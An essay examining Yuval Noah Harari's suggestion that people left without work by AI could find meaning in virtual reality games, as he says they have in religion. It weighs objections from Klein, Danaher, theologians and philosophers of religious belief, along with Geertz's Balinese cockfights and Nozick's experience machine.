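# Yuval Noah Harari on virtual reality games as a source of meaning for people without work

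## What did Harari say about games and people without work?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who trained as a medievalist. He lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is now a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His books, including *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, have sold more than 50 million copies, according to his World Economic Forum profile.

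Between 2015 and 2017, in interviews, in *Homo Deus* and in an essay for the Guardian, Harari suggested that artificial intelligence might leave most people with no work anyone would pay for. He thought they might spend their days on drugs, computer games and virtual worlds. He replied to those who found this bleak that people have found meaning in virtual reality games for thousands of years and have called them religions. His argument combines a forecast about jobs with a view about what makes a life meaningful, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

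### The useless class

Harari calls the people in this forecast the useless class. In a passage of *Homo Deus* that TED published as *The rise of the useless class* (2017), he writes that they are unemployable as well as unemployed, because algorithms do almost everything better than they can. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in a Vox interview, *Yuval Harari on why humans won't dominate Earth in 300 years* (2017), that such people would be useless to the economic, military and political system, but not to their mothers or children.

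Harari starts his argument by separating intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel. Humans and other animals have both, but most employers need only intelligence. In *Death Is Optional* (2015), a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the website Edge, he gave the example of a taxi driver, who can do countless things that a self-driving car cannot. But the passenger is paying only for the trip from A to B.

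Harari argues that specialisation makes people easier to replace. He thinks a robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely hard to build because it would have to make spear points, recognise edible mushrooms, track down a mammoth and dress wounds afterwards. A cardiologist's work is much narrower. For most modern jobs, he writes, 99 percent of human abilities are redundant, so a machine only has to outperform people at the remaining 1 percent.

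People who lost farm work to machines moved into factories, and later into shops and offices. Harari doubts that workers can move again, because he knows of only two kinds of human ability, physical and cognitive, and machines now compete in both. He does not accept that art is safe from machines. If a composer's brain is an organic algorithm that recognises patterns, he sees no reason why a silicon one could not do the same. He does not accept that work requiring human warmth is safe either, because a computer could detect a patient's fear from face, voice and words, as a doctor does, and also from sensors inside the body.

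Even if new jobs appear, the people who need them may not be able to do them. In a 2017 talk on *Homo Deus* at the Carnegie Council in New York, Harari said that earlier waves of automation moved workers from one low-skilled job to another, from the farm to a Detroit car plant and then to a Walmart checkout. A 50-year-old cashier who has to become a designer of virtual worlds has much more to learn, and may have to retrain again ten years later.

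Harari took his figures on automation from a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk from computers. The risk was 99 percent for telemarketers and 0.7 percent for archaeologists. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do. Harari reports their figures as the probability that people in those jobs will lose them by 2033, which is a much stronger claim because wages, laws and customers' tastes also affect who does the work.

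Harari's test for a safe job is also too strict, because it requires work that humans do better than algorithms. Economists would answer with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if a machine beats a person at every task, it can make economic sense to leave the person the tasks where the machine's lead is smallest, because machine time is worth more elsewhere. In a talk on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), the economist Tyler Cowen mentions this among his reasons to expect more leisure and no mass unemployment. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on, so it only weakens Harari's conclusion.

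### Intersubjective reality and Klein's objection

Harari's later comparison with religion rests on an idea that runs through his books, which he calls intersubjective reality. A river exists whatever anyone thinks of it, while a headache exists only for the person who has it. A dollar is intersubjective because it exists through the shared belief of many people, and if they all stopped believing in it, it would be just a piece of paper. Nations and companies also depend on shared belief. Harari writes in the *Homo Deus* passage that Toyota and Argentina have no body or mind, yet they own land and can sue in court. Five thousand years ago, the gods Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer in the same way.

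Things that Harari calls "imaginary" can still have real effects. In a New York Times conversation of May 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, he described a horse at market that sees a shiny disc change hands and doesn't know that it has just been sold. He also distinguished fiction from lying. A liar knowingly makes a false statement, whereas people can keep up a fiction while admitting that they invented it. His example is the US Constitution, which opens with "We the people" and includes a procedure for amending it.

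Klein used much the same idea to argue against the prediction of a useless class. He told Harari in 2017 that being useful is different from being valued, because value is a story and people are good at making up new stories about what they need. For example, they have persuaded themselves that old grape juice can be worth a thousand dollars. A huge share of Americans farmed in 1900, and very few did by 2000. Klein said many of the jobs that replaced farming, including his own podcasting, are less useful by any objective measure, but people pay for them anyway, often because they want human company. Students like having teachers even though they could read the books at home, and Harari goes on a silent meditation retreat for 60 days even though he could get the instructions from a computer and sit alone in a room for free.

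Harari answered that computers would soon read human emotions better than people do, and that a taxi driver who loses his job at 50 will find it very hard to start again as a yoga teacher. His point about retraining is good. His point about emotions doesn't answer Klein's point about what customers want, because someone who goes on a retreat to be among people would not get that from a machine, however well it read emotions.

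The same disagreement came up nine years later at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. In the discussion after Harari's talk, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the neuroscientist chairing suggested that people would keep valuing human authors, just as they value Usain Bolt even though a robot might outrun him. Harari asked whether she would take financial advice from a woman with a life story or from an AI that had none but gave better advice. Each chose an example that suited their own argument, since investors want returns, while spectators and pupils often want a person. Nobody has shown how many displaced workers could earn a living from the demand for human company.

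By 2022 Harari had moved some way towards Klein's argument, with the addition of public funding. In an interview with the TED Audio Collective, which The Journal, an Irish news site, checked against its transcript, he said the dystopian scenarios might not come true if societies treated raising children and building communities as important jobs and paid for them.

At the end of 2026, Harari's useless class is still a forecast. AI does much more of the cognitive work he had in mind than it did in 2017, but there is no country where most people have lost their economic use. Harari himself still used the future tense at Davos in January, when he said that AIs "will take many human jobs". Cowen says that AI has made him busier and that he works much harder, but he is a well-known economist, not a typical worker, and his case tells us little about cashiers. Frey and Osborne's forecast, as Harari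 reads it, has seven years left to run.

### From a wild guess to an essay

Harari first made the remark about games in passing, in a 2015 conversation with Kahneman. Kahneman asked what would happen to society when people became superfluous, and warned of mass unemployment and unrest. Harari said he had no solution. He thought food would probably not be a problem, but boredom and finding some sense of meaning would be. His best guess for most people was "a combination of drugs and computer games", which he said was already happening. He called this "just a wild guess" and moved on to the Industrial Revolution.

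A minute later, Harari discussed religion in a quite different role from the one he would give it in 2017. He recalled the Mahdi, who set up an Islamic theocracy in Sudan, and Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and led the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which at least 20 million people died. Both looked to scripture or revelation for an answer to the upheavals of the industrial age, and according to Harari, both failed. This doesn't contradict what he said later, since a faith may console a person without telling a government what to do about factories. But the people in his examples, shaken by economic change, went to war for a system of imagined rules instead of living contentedly inside one.

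L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, replied within the week in *The Ageless and the Useless*, a post on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He thought the forecast plausible and praised Harari for invoking the boy who cried wolf, since the wolf does eventually come in that story. But he was troubled that Harari hadn't asked what, exactly, automation is liberating people for. In the 1950s, the philosopher Hannah Arendt had written of "a society of laborers without labor". She argued that the modern age had glorified work for so long that people no longer knew the higher activities that would make freedom from work worth having. If she was right, games might fill people's free time without restoring their knowledge of what makes it worthwhile. Arendt was wrong to expect automation to empty the factories within a few decades, but Sacasas's question doesn't depend on when that happens.

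Harari shared some of this doubt when he launched *Homo Deus* in London in September 2016. Richard Smith, in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reports that Harari called the prospect "a distant possibility". Harari was wary of the idea that the useless class might play football, travel and read poetry. He said that happiness depends on feeling that one's life has meaning, and he questioned where people would find meaning in a life of leisure. He suggested that being irrelevant may be worse than being destroyed.

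Harari's 2015 guess became a short passage in the book. He writes that technology will probably make it possible to feed people who do nothing, but that something has to keep them occupied and content. One answer, he suggests, might be drugs and computer games. He says unnecessary people might spend more and more time in three-dimensional virtual worlds more exciting than "the drab reality outside".

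The comparison with religion became prominent in Harari's interviews of early 2017. In February he told TIME that computer games were "one answer from experts", and that they sound dystopian only until one realises that billions of people have already found meaning in such games, under the name of religion. He made the same comparison that month in *The Post-Human World*, an interview with Derek Thompson for The Atlantic, and added a story about hunting Pokémon with his nephew. The subject came up in March in *Reality and the Imagination*, an episode of the writer Sam Harris's podcast (2017), and then with Klein. Harari told Klein that drugs and computer games were the best answers "so far", and that the new games would be far more persuasive than the old ones because engineers could build heavens and hells out of bits.

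The Guardian essay followed in May 2017. The philosopher John Danaher quotes it at length in a critique on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He summarizes its thesis as the claim that a life of virtual reality games would be neither bizarre nor tragic. Harari reused a sentence from *Homo Deus* almost word for word, but changed the "drab reality outside" to the "real world" outside, putting "real world" in quotation marks. He supported the thesis by pointing to religion, consumerism and what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called deep play, games in which people invest so much that the stakes become real.

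By 2018, when *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* was published, Harari had shifted his emphasis to politics. His Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) opens with a section on "The Growing Fear of Irrelevance," and its larger subject is the concentration of power in a small elite.

### Does he recommend it?

In June 2022 the website Mind Matters (2022) presented Harari's words to Kahneman as something he had told the world's most influential people that April, and called him an adviser to Klaus Schwab, then head of the World Economic Forum. In November 2023 a man on Instagram played a clip of the words as proof of what the Forum was planning. Uliana Malashenko (2023), in a *Fact Check* for the website Lead Stories, traced the clip to the 2015 Edge conversation, which the Forum had no part in. The clip leaves out Harari's statement that he has no solution, and also the phrase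 "wild guess". Harari has spoken at the Forum's meetings, but *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*, by AAP FactCheck, reports that a spokesman said he was neither an adviser nor an employee.

Malashenko concludes that Harari was warning about this future, not praising it. Harari never proposed it as a plan, but this conclusion is a little too simple for what he said about games. When he spoke to Kahneman, he sounded more resigned than alarmed, and in the Guardian he set out to reassure readers. He does not recommend that people live this way, but he argues that if they end up doing so, their lives need not lack meaning.

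His other statements are darker. Thompson asked him to imagine that most people have a basic income, wonderful drugs and virtual reality games, and that nobody starves or strives. Harari said most philosophers would call that a dystopia, "a far worse world". He then offered the comparison with religion as something "you could argue", but did not say whether he agreed with the philosophers.

Harari goes further in *Homo Deus*. Right after the sentence about virtual worlds, he writes that this way of living would be "a mortal blow to the liberal belief" that human lives and experiences are sacred, and asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who devour artificial experiences. His reasoning depends on the account of liberalism he gave at the Carnegie Council. He said that for some three centuries people have treated human feelings as the highest authority, holding that the voter decides who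 governs and that the customer is always right. Harari expects this reverence for feelings to fade if machines can produce them on demand for people who contribute nothing. This may be correct as a prediction about attitudes, but it is weaker as an argument, because a liberal who takes feelings as the final authority has no obvious reason to discount a happy player's feelings because of their source. The passage does not appear in the reassuring version Harari gave journalists a few months later.

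Harari's gravest warning is about power. "Once you are superfluous, you don't have power," he told Kahneman, who had wondered whether the unemployed might turn violent. Medieval peasants revolted repeatedly and always failed. In Harari's view, the masses won power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because states needed them as soldiers and factory workers. Even Hitler and Stalin built schools and hospitals, he said at the Carnegie Council, because a strong army requires millions of healthy recruits. Without that need, states lose the motive to provide such services. Sweden might keep its welfare state out of habit, but he thought expecting Washington to tax Google to help jobless Bangladeshi textile workers was like believing in Santa Claus. He added that algorithmic surveillance makes it easier than ever to suppress people who object.

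Pensioners don't fit this theory well. In rich democracies they do little paid work and don't serve as soldiers, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners have the support of a working majority that expects to grow old and wants the same treatment, and a useless class that made up most of the population would have no such allies.

Harari's political warning and his Guardian essay are more consistent than their tones suggest. He thinks people without work could probably find something to live for, but he is much less sure that anyone would have a reason to keep feeding them. The essay presents only the first, more comforting view.

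### What he says in 2026

Harari has not changed his mind about jobs. In the New York Times conversation, as at Davos, he compared AIs to a wave of immigrants who will take a lot of jobs. He still holds that machines can be intelligent without feeling anything, and at Davos he based his advice on that. He said that people who define themselves by their ability to think in words will see their identity collapse, so their place in the world depends on non-verbal feelings and on wisdom that words cannot express. He did not mention computer games at Davos.

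Harari's main worry has shifted. He told Klein in the New York Times that the real danger is millions of AI boyfriends and girlfriends changing the psychology of a generation. Social media companies have competed for attention, and AI companies now compete for intimacy, which has more influence on what people buy and believe. The autumn's interviews also address who holds power. In *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes*, he discussed with Nicola Abe (2026) how technocrats promote AI to do without humans. The headline of an October conversation, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), quotes him as saying that fascism is not the worst case, because "fascism is still human".

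None of this retracts Harari's 2017 suggestion, but it does make it less comforting. He said then that the coming games would be far more persuasive than any religion, and he counted this in their favour. He now describes persuasive technology as a way of hacking people. He also recommended three books to Klein's listeners, including Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which he praised for showing that rulers can control people more effectively through pleasure than through terror.

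## Is religion a virtual reality game?

Harari compared religion to a virtual reality game for at least five audiences in the first half of 2017, in nearly the same terms each time. He told TIME that people invent rules that exist only in their imagination, then spend their lives trying to gain points and avoid losing them, and that anyone with enough points at death passes to the next level, heaven. The Guardian essay, in the passages Danaher quotes for the IEET, gives sample rules, such as not eating pork and saying the same prayers a set number of times a day. In *Brains, Bodies, Minds … and Techno-Religions* (2017), a podcast with Kyle Russell and Sonal Chokshi of the investment firm a16z, Harari used himself as an example, saying that he loses points if he eats non-kosher food. When Chokshi, who grew up Hindu, suggested that karma is a game of adding and subtracting points over many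 lifetimes, Harari replied, "Exactly."

Harari told Thompson about playing Pokémon Go, a phone game that shows cartoon creatures on the camera's picture of the street. He and his nephew were out hunting the creatures when they met some other children, and a small fight broke out over creatures that Harari couldn't see. The fight reminded him of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When he looks at the stones of Jerusalem, he sees only stones, while Christians, Jews and Muslims see a holy city. In the Guardian he called the Bible and the Quran "smartbooks", comparing their effect on believers to the smartphone's effect on the children.

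The story shows that people can care intensely about things a camera would not pick up, but the same is true of almost everything in social life. A camera would not show who owns a building in Jerusalem, for example. Danaher points out that Harari never defines a virtual reality game. Harari seems to call religion virtual because its rules come from human minds, and a game because people pursue goals and compete. Danaher objects that everything is virtual on this definition. A job would also count as a virtual reality game, since wages are paid in intersubjective money and a promotion resembles reaching the next level. People who lost their jobs would then have lost one game and could take up another. This description makes unemployment sound less serious without helping people decide which games are worth playing.

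Harari's other example is consumerism. Shoppers gain points for new cars, expensive brands and holidays abroad, and those with the most points tell themselves that they have won. In one way this suits his argument better than religion does, because few shoppers think that God set the rules. But it's a poor example of a game that satisfies its players. Harari told Russell and Chokshi that people have not become more satisfied as their conditions improved, because their expectations rose too. He also told them that people who depended on a basic income would have no way of getting more. That would leave the useless class with little hope of winning at consumerism.

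Danaher reconstructs the argument in three lines. With the first two swapped, they come to this:

1. We already draw great meaning and value from virtual reality games.
2. If we do, then a future spent in virtual reality games will also give us great meaning and value.
3. Therefore, a future spent in such games will give us great meaning and value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the two premises. Danaher considers the conditional premise almost a tautology, although he notes that some games may be better than others. The first premise, about what people already do, depends mostly on the example of religion, and believers dispute it.

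### Points, grace and caricature

PJ Media's *Vox Interview Features the Worst Description of Christianity Ever*, a reply to the Klein interview from March 2017, objects that in Christianity nobody gets points with God by following rules. It cites Paul's letter to the Ephesians, which describes salvation as a gift and "not a result of works". It adds that good works follow from faith, and that God forgives sins instead of deducting points for them.

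The Catholic theologian Marc Rugani gives a fuller version of this theology in *Cur Homo Deus?* (2022), a reply to *Homo Deus* as a whole. He draws on the eleventh-century work of Anselm of Canterbury. Anselm held that human beings owe God a debt for their sins, that they cannot be perfectly happy while they owe it, and that they cannot pay it. In his account, God mercifully became human so that the debt could be paid. If Anselm was right, no believer could collect enough points to pay the debt. Anselm also thought that rational beings exist to love the highest good for its own sake, which a person who prays to raise a score is not doing.

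Harari could drop the idea of scoring and keep most of his comparison. He would say that people invented grace just as they invented the points. Scoring also fits some traditions better than Protestant Christianity. Chokshi brought up karma unprompted, and the Quran describes God weighing deeds on a scale. Even Catholics, who hold that grace comes first, speak of the merit of good works. So the Christian reply shows that Harari describes a major religion badly, but it doesn't affect his claim that people invented the rules.

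Still, Harari leaves out grace, and this matters for people without work. Grace offers worth to people who have achieved nothing, whereas points rank people by what they achieve, much as the labour market does. If grace is part of what Christians find meaningful in their faith, it might be the part that a useless class needs most.

Rabbi Jeremy Rosen objects to Harari's portrayal of religion as well as to the scoring. In *Yuval Harari and Religion*, he says that Harari attacks a "biased, misleading caricature". Harari wrote in *21 Lessons* that, according to mainstream Judaism, the cosmos exists so that rabbis can study scripture. Rosen considers himself mainstream but doesn't believe this, and he adds that many ideas in rabbinic commentary are metaphors. He bases his own religion on experience, feeling and study, and says it gives him a framework for living that connects him with his history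 and community.

This answer partly supports Harari. Practice and study matter much more to Rosen than the literal truth of the old stories, so some of religion's meaning may not depend on those stories being true. But Rosen also names things that a newly designed game can't give its players, such as ancestors who kept the same rules.

### Do believers treat their religion as a game?

Danaher is a religious sceptic who thinks the rules are illusory, and the comparison appeals to him, but he rejects it as an argument. He says devout people do not think they live in a virtual world. They think God gave them the rules, and they are trying to be true to those rules, not to level up. Harari describes religion as someone who has seen through it, which Danaher compares to pulling the mask off the ghost at the end of *Scooby-Doo*. People who spend their lives in computer games will presumably know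 they are playing. If believers find meaning in rules they think are real, that is no evidence that anyone would find it in rules they knew were invented. Harari's own wording gives Danaher some support, because Harari told Klein that the rules don't really exist "but you believe these rules".

Harari treats three questions as one. He needs to ask separately whether religious doctrines are true, whether believers treat them as a game, and whether religion would still give believers meaning if they came to see its doctrines as human inventions.

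Harari says least about truth. He told Thompson that nothing in reality corresponds to the rules, but he didn't argue for it. Rugani replies that Harari can't prove this, since failing to detect God empirically doesn't show that there is no God. If God did choose Jerusalem, the city is holy whatever its stones look like. But Harari's argument doesn't require atheism. Christians believe that Jesus was the son of God and Muslims believe that he was not, so at least one of these faiths is wrong about something central, yet people find meaning in both. A life can therefore feel meaningful when it rests on a false doctrine. Danaher doubts that it would feel meaningful if nobody believed the doctrine, and the example of the two faiths doesn't show that it would.

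Some research on how people believe gives Harari more support. Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher at Florida State University, argued in his 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe* that much of what people call religious belief differs in kind from ordinary belief and is closer to imagining. He calls ordinary belief "factual belief" and the religious kind "religious credence." Van Leeuwen (2026) gives the example of someone who thinks the supermarket is open until nine. Good evidence to the contrary changes that person's mind so quickly that they barely notice. Religious credence resists evidence because it marks who belongs to the group, and someone who gave it up as soon as they met contrary evidence would be a poor member.

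Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, explains the contrast in more detail in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge can't help believing it, stops believing it after looking and finding none, acts on it wherever it matters, and takes it for granted when imagining a guest opening the door. According to Van Leeuwen, credence is voluntary, survives contrary evidence, guides action mainly in religious settings, and has little influence on the rest of a person's thinking. One of his examples is a member of the Vineyard, an evangelical movement, who got a shock from a coffeemaker. This person called it an attack by a demon in religious settings, but at other times described it as an ordinary shock and repaired the machine.

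The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann met people like this during her fieldwork with charismatic evangelicals in Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area. *The Faith Frame* (Luhrmann, 2018) reports that they said nothing was impossible with God, but never asked God to write their term papers. One pastor advised the congregation to accept a message from God that told them to be calm, but to pray with others before acting on one that told them to quit their jobs and move to Los Angeles. They thought their faith would wither without church, Bible reading and at least half an hour of prayer a day, but they never said that believing in the kitchen table took similar effort.

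Luhrmann also describes an experiment by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris among the Vezo, a fishing people in Madagascar. Some people heard about a man who died of malaria in hospital. Others heard about a man who died at home, and whose family dreamt about him and built him a tomb. Astuti and Harris then asked which of the man's functions continued after death, such as whether his heart beat or he knew his wife's name. Most answers were no in both cases, but people said that significantly more functions continued for the man with the tomb. Reminders of the ancestors seem to have changed what people were willing to say about death. At the end of one major ritual, the head of the family Astuti lived with finished his speech to the dead by joking that there would be no reply, and people laughed.

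Luhrmann concludes that believers move in and out of a "faith frame" much as people move in and out of play, except that believers are also making serious claims about the world. According to Williams's (2022) review of her later book, *How God Becomes Real*, she thinks faith differs from pretending because the gods respond. Believers experience them as others who can surprise them and make demands on them, and the relationship does people good only if those others feel real. This partly restores Danaher's objection, because although believers may have to work at their faith as players work at a game, they do so to feel that their gods are really there.

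Van Leeuwen doesn't claim that churchgoers knowingly play a game either. He describes credence as a reverential attitude that forms part of who a person is. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) interprets him as saying that people are typically aware only "at some level" that they don't believe what they profess, and that this awareness can disappear. In *Capturing Cognitive Flexibility*, a reply to critics, Van Leeuwen (2025) adds that many people, and probably most, have both a factual and a religious layer of thought, but that researchers still have to find out how common this is in each community.

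His critics think that ordinary belief explains most of the evidence. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who is 75 percent confident that prayer heals would still be sensible to see a doctor. He also asks why, if credence is so much like imagining, believers mind when it conflicts with the facts. People can easily imagine that the Earth is young while believing that it is old, but creationists typically reject the science, which suggests that they hold only one view about the Earth's age. Levy argues in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* that the content of people's beliefs often explains their odd behaviour better than a special attitude does. For example, someone who sincerely believes that God's plans are inscrutable has little reason to expect God's help with a term paper.

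Evidence on prayer falls between the two sides. *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers* (2025) reports that belief rises more after successful prayers than it falls after failed ones, but that failures do count against it for most believers. People whose belief was pure make-believe would have no reason to revise it. Some believers also act in ways that leave little doubt that their belief is real. Luhrmann mentions Christian Scientists who refuse medical care and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died expecting to join a spaceship behind a comet, though she considers such cases relatively rare.

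Danaher makes believers sound more uniformly certain than they are. Many of them doubt, switch between religious and everyday explanations, and use their imaginations to keep God in mind. But "game" is still the wrong word for what they do, because most people who pray hope that someone is listening.

### Would the meaning survive?

Van Leeuwen thinks that some people find life more meaningful when they give it "an imagined supernatural gloss". Schwitzgebel gives the plausible example of a Jewish person who says at a Passover Seder that God spared our firstborn sons, but at other times readily accepts, or even insists, that the story is historically false. Saying the words affirms that the speaker is Jewish, whether or not the story is true.

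Luhrmann also spent time with followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who had lost faith in him. They had been with him at the end of his commune in Oregon, and they went on thinking he was a good man despite rumours that his closest aide had tried to poison another follower. They changed their minds only when an FBI helicopter landed in the compound, and then they fled. Following him had been central to their identity, but it depended on believing he was a good man, and they no longer could.

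People might also stop noticing that they are pretending. Levy argues that someone can become so absorbed in a playful fantasy that they mistake it for a belief. He calls this state a "shmelief", though he thinks it is less common than others have suggested. A persuasive enough virtual world might have this effect on some players. Their sense of meaning would then depend on a confusion and be as fragile as the Rajneeshis' trust.

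Some of what people want from a religion doesn't depend on its story being true. Someone who values the family meal, the songs and a link with earlier generations can keep all of them after deciding that people made up the story. But a mother who prays because she hopes to see her dead child again needs the story to be true.

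## If imagined rules already give meaning, would computer games do so too?

To answer Danaher, Harari needs an example of people who find meaning in something they know is a game. He offered one in the Guardian essay, Balinese cockfights. Danaher finds this more persuasive than the comparison with religion, because the Balinese presumably knew they were playing a game.

We can test the argument by imagining a 50-year-old taxi driver who loses his job to self-driving cars and lives on a basic income. He leads a team of 25 in an online fantasy game. Four evenings a week they fight a dragon that no team can beat without months of practice. He plans the fights, settles quarrels over treasure and talks new players through their mistakes. He is good at it, and other players know his name.

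### What happened at the cockfights

Harari took the example of Balinese cockfights from Clifford Geertz, who arrived in a village in Bali in April 1958. In a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, Harari writes that the fights had "a substantial impact on the social, economic and political standing" of players and spectators. People kept holding them after the government banned them, risking arrest and heavy fines. Harari concludes that players can give a made-up game so much meaning "that it becomes reality".

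Geertz (1972), in *Deep play*, reported almost the opposite about social standing, writing that "no one's status really changes". Balinese men inherited their rank, and a cockfight could only briefly affirm or insult it. The exceptions were a few compulsive gamblers who ruined themselves, mostly on the smaller fights, and even they lost money and respect more than rank. The best known, a high-caste man, had sold most of his land. His neighbours privately thought him a fool but publicly treated him with all the politeness his rank required.

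Fortunes changed little either, although the stakes were high. Geertz recorded the main bet, between the two owners and their allies, at 57 fights. The average was 85 ringgits, when a labourer earned about three a day. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had called gambling on this scale "deep play" and thought it irrational. If a man with £1,000 bets £500 on an even chance, losing will hurt him more than winning will please him, because each pound matters more to him when he has fewer. The same is true of his opponent, so together they can expect more pain than pleasure.

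The Balinese took great care to match the birds evenly in big cockfights. In the 14 fights with the largest bets, the favourite won seven times and the underdog seven, so regular players roughly broke even over the years. According to Geertz, they bet heavily because a large sum put their pride and dignity at risk in front of people they knew. He thought the meaning this added was worth more to them than the money it cost.

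In one respect, Geertz's version supports Harari's argument better than Harari's own version does. Geertz describes men who cared passionately about a game that changed almost nothing outside it. If the fights had really decided who was important in the village, they would have been a poor model for a computer game, which has no such effect.

His explanation of why they cared is less helpful to Harari. The men brought their existing rivalries to the ring. They had to bet on their relatives' birds, and on their village's birds against outsiders', and a fight between two birds with no local backing bored nearly everyone. The men in the deepest matches were the "solid citizenry" who already dominated village life. The very poor and the socially despised played roulette and dice for tiny sums at the edge of the crowd. Harari's useless class would have more in common with these gamblers than with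 the owners of the birds. If a game gets its depth from players staking the social standing they already have, it can't easily give standing to people who have lost theirs.

An online game can create its own hierarchy, and the taxi driver has risen in one. Geertz's study of the village doesn't show whether such a hierarchy would be enough to give a game meaning. He compared the cockfight to *King Lear* and *Crime and Punishment* because it let people look closely at pride, rage and loss without the usual consequences, but he didn't think it became reality. People without jobs would still have plenty of pride and loss to explore in games, but on this view a game gets much of its meaning from the rest of the players' lives.

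### Part of a life or all of it

Danaher takes a narrower definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who called it a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Swimmers in a 100-metre race, for example, try to cover the distance as fast as they can but accept rules against flippers and motors. The obstacles are unnecessary because someone who only wanted to reach the other end of the pool could walk round it.

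By this definition, driving a taxi was not a game, because the driver took the quickest road and welcomed any device that made the trip easier. Killing the dragon is a game, because he accepts rules that make it harder, and a button that killed it at once would spoil it for him. Most religion isn't a game in this sense, since believers don't regard God's commands as unnecessary obstacles. That leaves cockfights, sports and hobbies as Harari's remaining examples of games.

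Danaher agrees that many people live for their sports and hobbies, and find friends and some social standing through them. But he suspects that in every known case of deep play, the players also had jobs, families and other projects that seemed to them to connect with the objective world. In 2017 he thought it was "hard to say" what would happen if games became most or all of life. Geertz's villagers fit his description well. They held cockfights about every two and a half days, but they also belonged to kin groups, irrigation societies and temple congregations.

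Still, losing a job doesn't turn the whole of life into a game. The taxi driver may have a daughter, neighbours and an allotment, and Harari says that the useless class would still matter to their families. So he only needs to show that a game can replace a job while the rest of life goes on, and Danaher's objection doesn't rule that out. The objection becomes much more serious if the new virtual worlds are as absorbing as Harari expects, because players might then neglect their families and give up their other activities.

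### Danaher moves closer to Harari

Two years later, in *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) defended a future close to the one he had doubted. He argued that most people would be better off without work, but that automation threatens to leave them with little to achieve. One remedy he proposed was a "Virtual Utopia", in which people would stop competing with machines and retreat to virtual worlds, though he admitted that this looks like giving up.

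*Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023) sets out Danaher's reasoning. He expects machines to take over much of science, and practical moral problems such as distributing food and wealth, leaving people fewer chances to contribute to knowledge or to the good of others, though art might remain open to them. In his utopia, people would knowingly pursue goals that hardly matter in themselves. They would gain from the playing itself, through skill, free choice and pride in doing something well. Danaher had come to think that people could know they were playing and still live well.

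Danaher developed the case in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook. He assumes that a meaningful life has to satisfy the person living it and make some positive difference to the world, by adding to what is good, true or beautiful. He treats meaning as a matter of degree. He then distinguishes two ideas of virtual reality. In the "technological vision", it is a computer-simulated world. In the "anthropocentric vision", which he credits above all to Harari, it is anything that human minds add to the physical world, including money, marriage and companies.

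The second idea leads to what Danaher calls the "no difference" argument, a version of the one he had reconstructed from Harari's essay. According to this argument, new technology is nothing to worry about because much of what people value is already virtual in the wide sense. Danaher rejected this in 2017. In the handbook he finds it "somewhat compelling", but says Harari's side can push it too far. People have always been able to imagine other worlds, but only those with strong imaginations or psychedelic drugs could experience them vividly. Danaher considers it a significant difference that computers may let anyone do so.

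A more basic problem is that the argument uses "virtual" in two senses. The driver's fares were virtual in Harari's sense, but they paid for his groceries, and his passengers got home. The gold he wins from the dragon is virtual in that sense too, but it also exists only in the game, where it buys him a better sword. The argument does show that a thing isn't worthless just because humans invented it, but not that a computer game can do everything that money and marriage do.

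Danaher's own case is better because he looks at what players do. They can make real friends, help people in trouble and develop a skill that is measured against a demanding standard. He thinks a skilful performance can be beautiful, and that games, like sports, can test and train a person's character. The taxi driver does most of this in an ordinary week. When a teammate's father dies, he stays online with her until three in the morning, and his kindness is as real as it would have been over the phone.

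Danaher also points to sports stars and actors, whose lives can obviously be meaningful even though they work in invented situations. But they have audiences, and usually salaries, so they are odd models for people whom the economy doesn't need. *The Virtual Society* (Rodley, 2025), a philosophy thesis from the University of Waikato, gives an example from gaming. In *Getting Over It*, players climb a mountain with very precise movements, and fewer than one in ten reach the top. In 2023 a player called Blastbolt became the first to do it in under a minute, which is a real achievement, and more than a million people have watched the recording. Few players will ever have such an audience, but the same is true of most amateur swimmers.

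### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it. He thought people want to do things, "not just have the experience of doing them", and that the machine would confine them to a man-made reality. Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, but his thought experiment has become the standard objection to a virtual life.

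Danaher replies that Nozick's example mixes simulation with deception, because people in the machine don't know where they are. A virtual life might be much less objectionable if people chose it freely, knew what it was and could leave at any time. They could also share it with other real people. Rodley adds, following the philosopher David Chalmers, that Nozick's machine runs a script, whereas users of virtual reality make choices that affect what happens. The taxi driver's game has very little in common with the tank, since he knows that he is playing, can log off for dinner, has 24 human teammates and can lose the fight through a bad decision.

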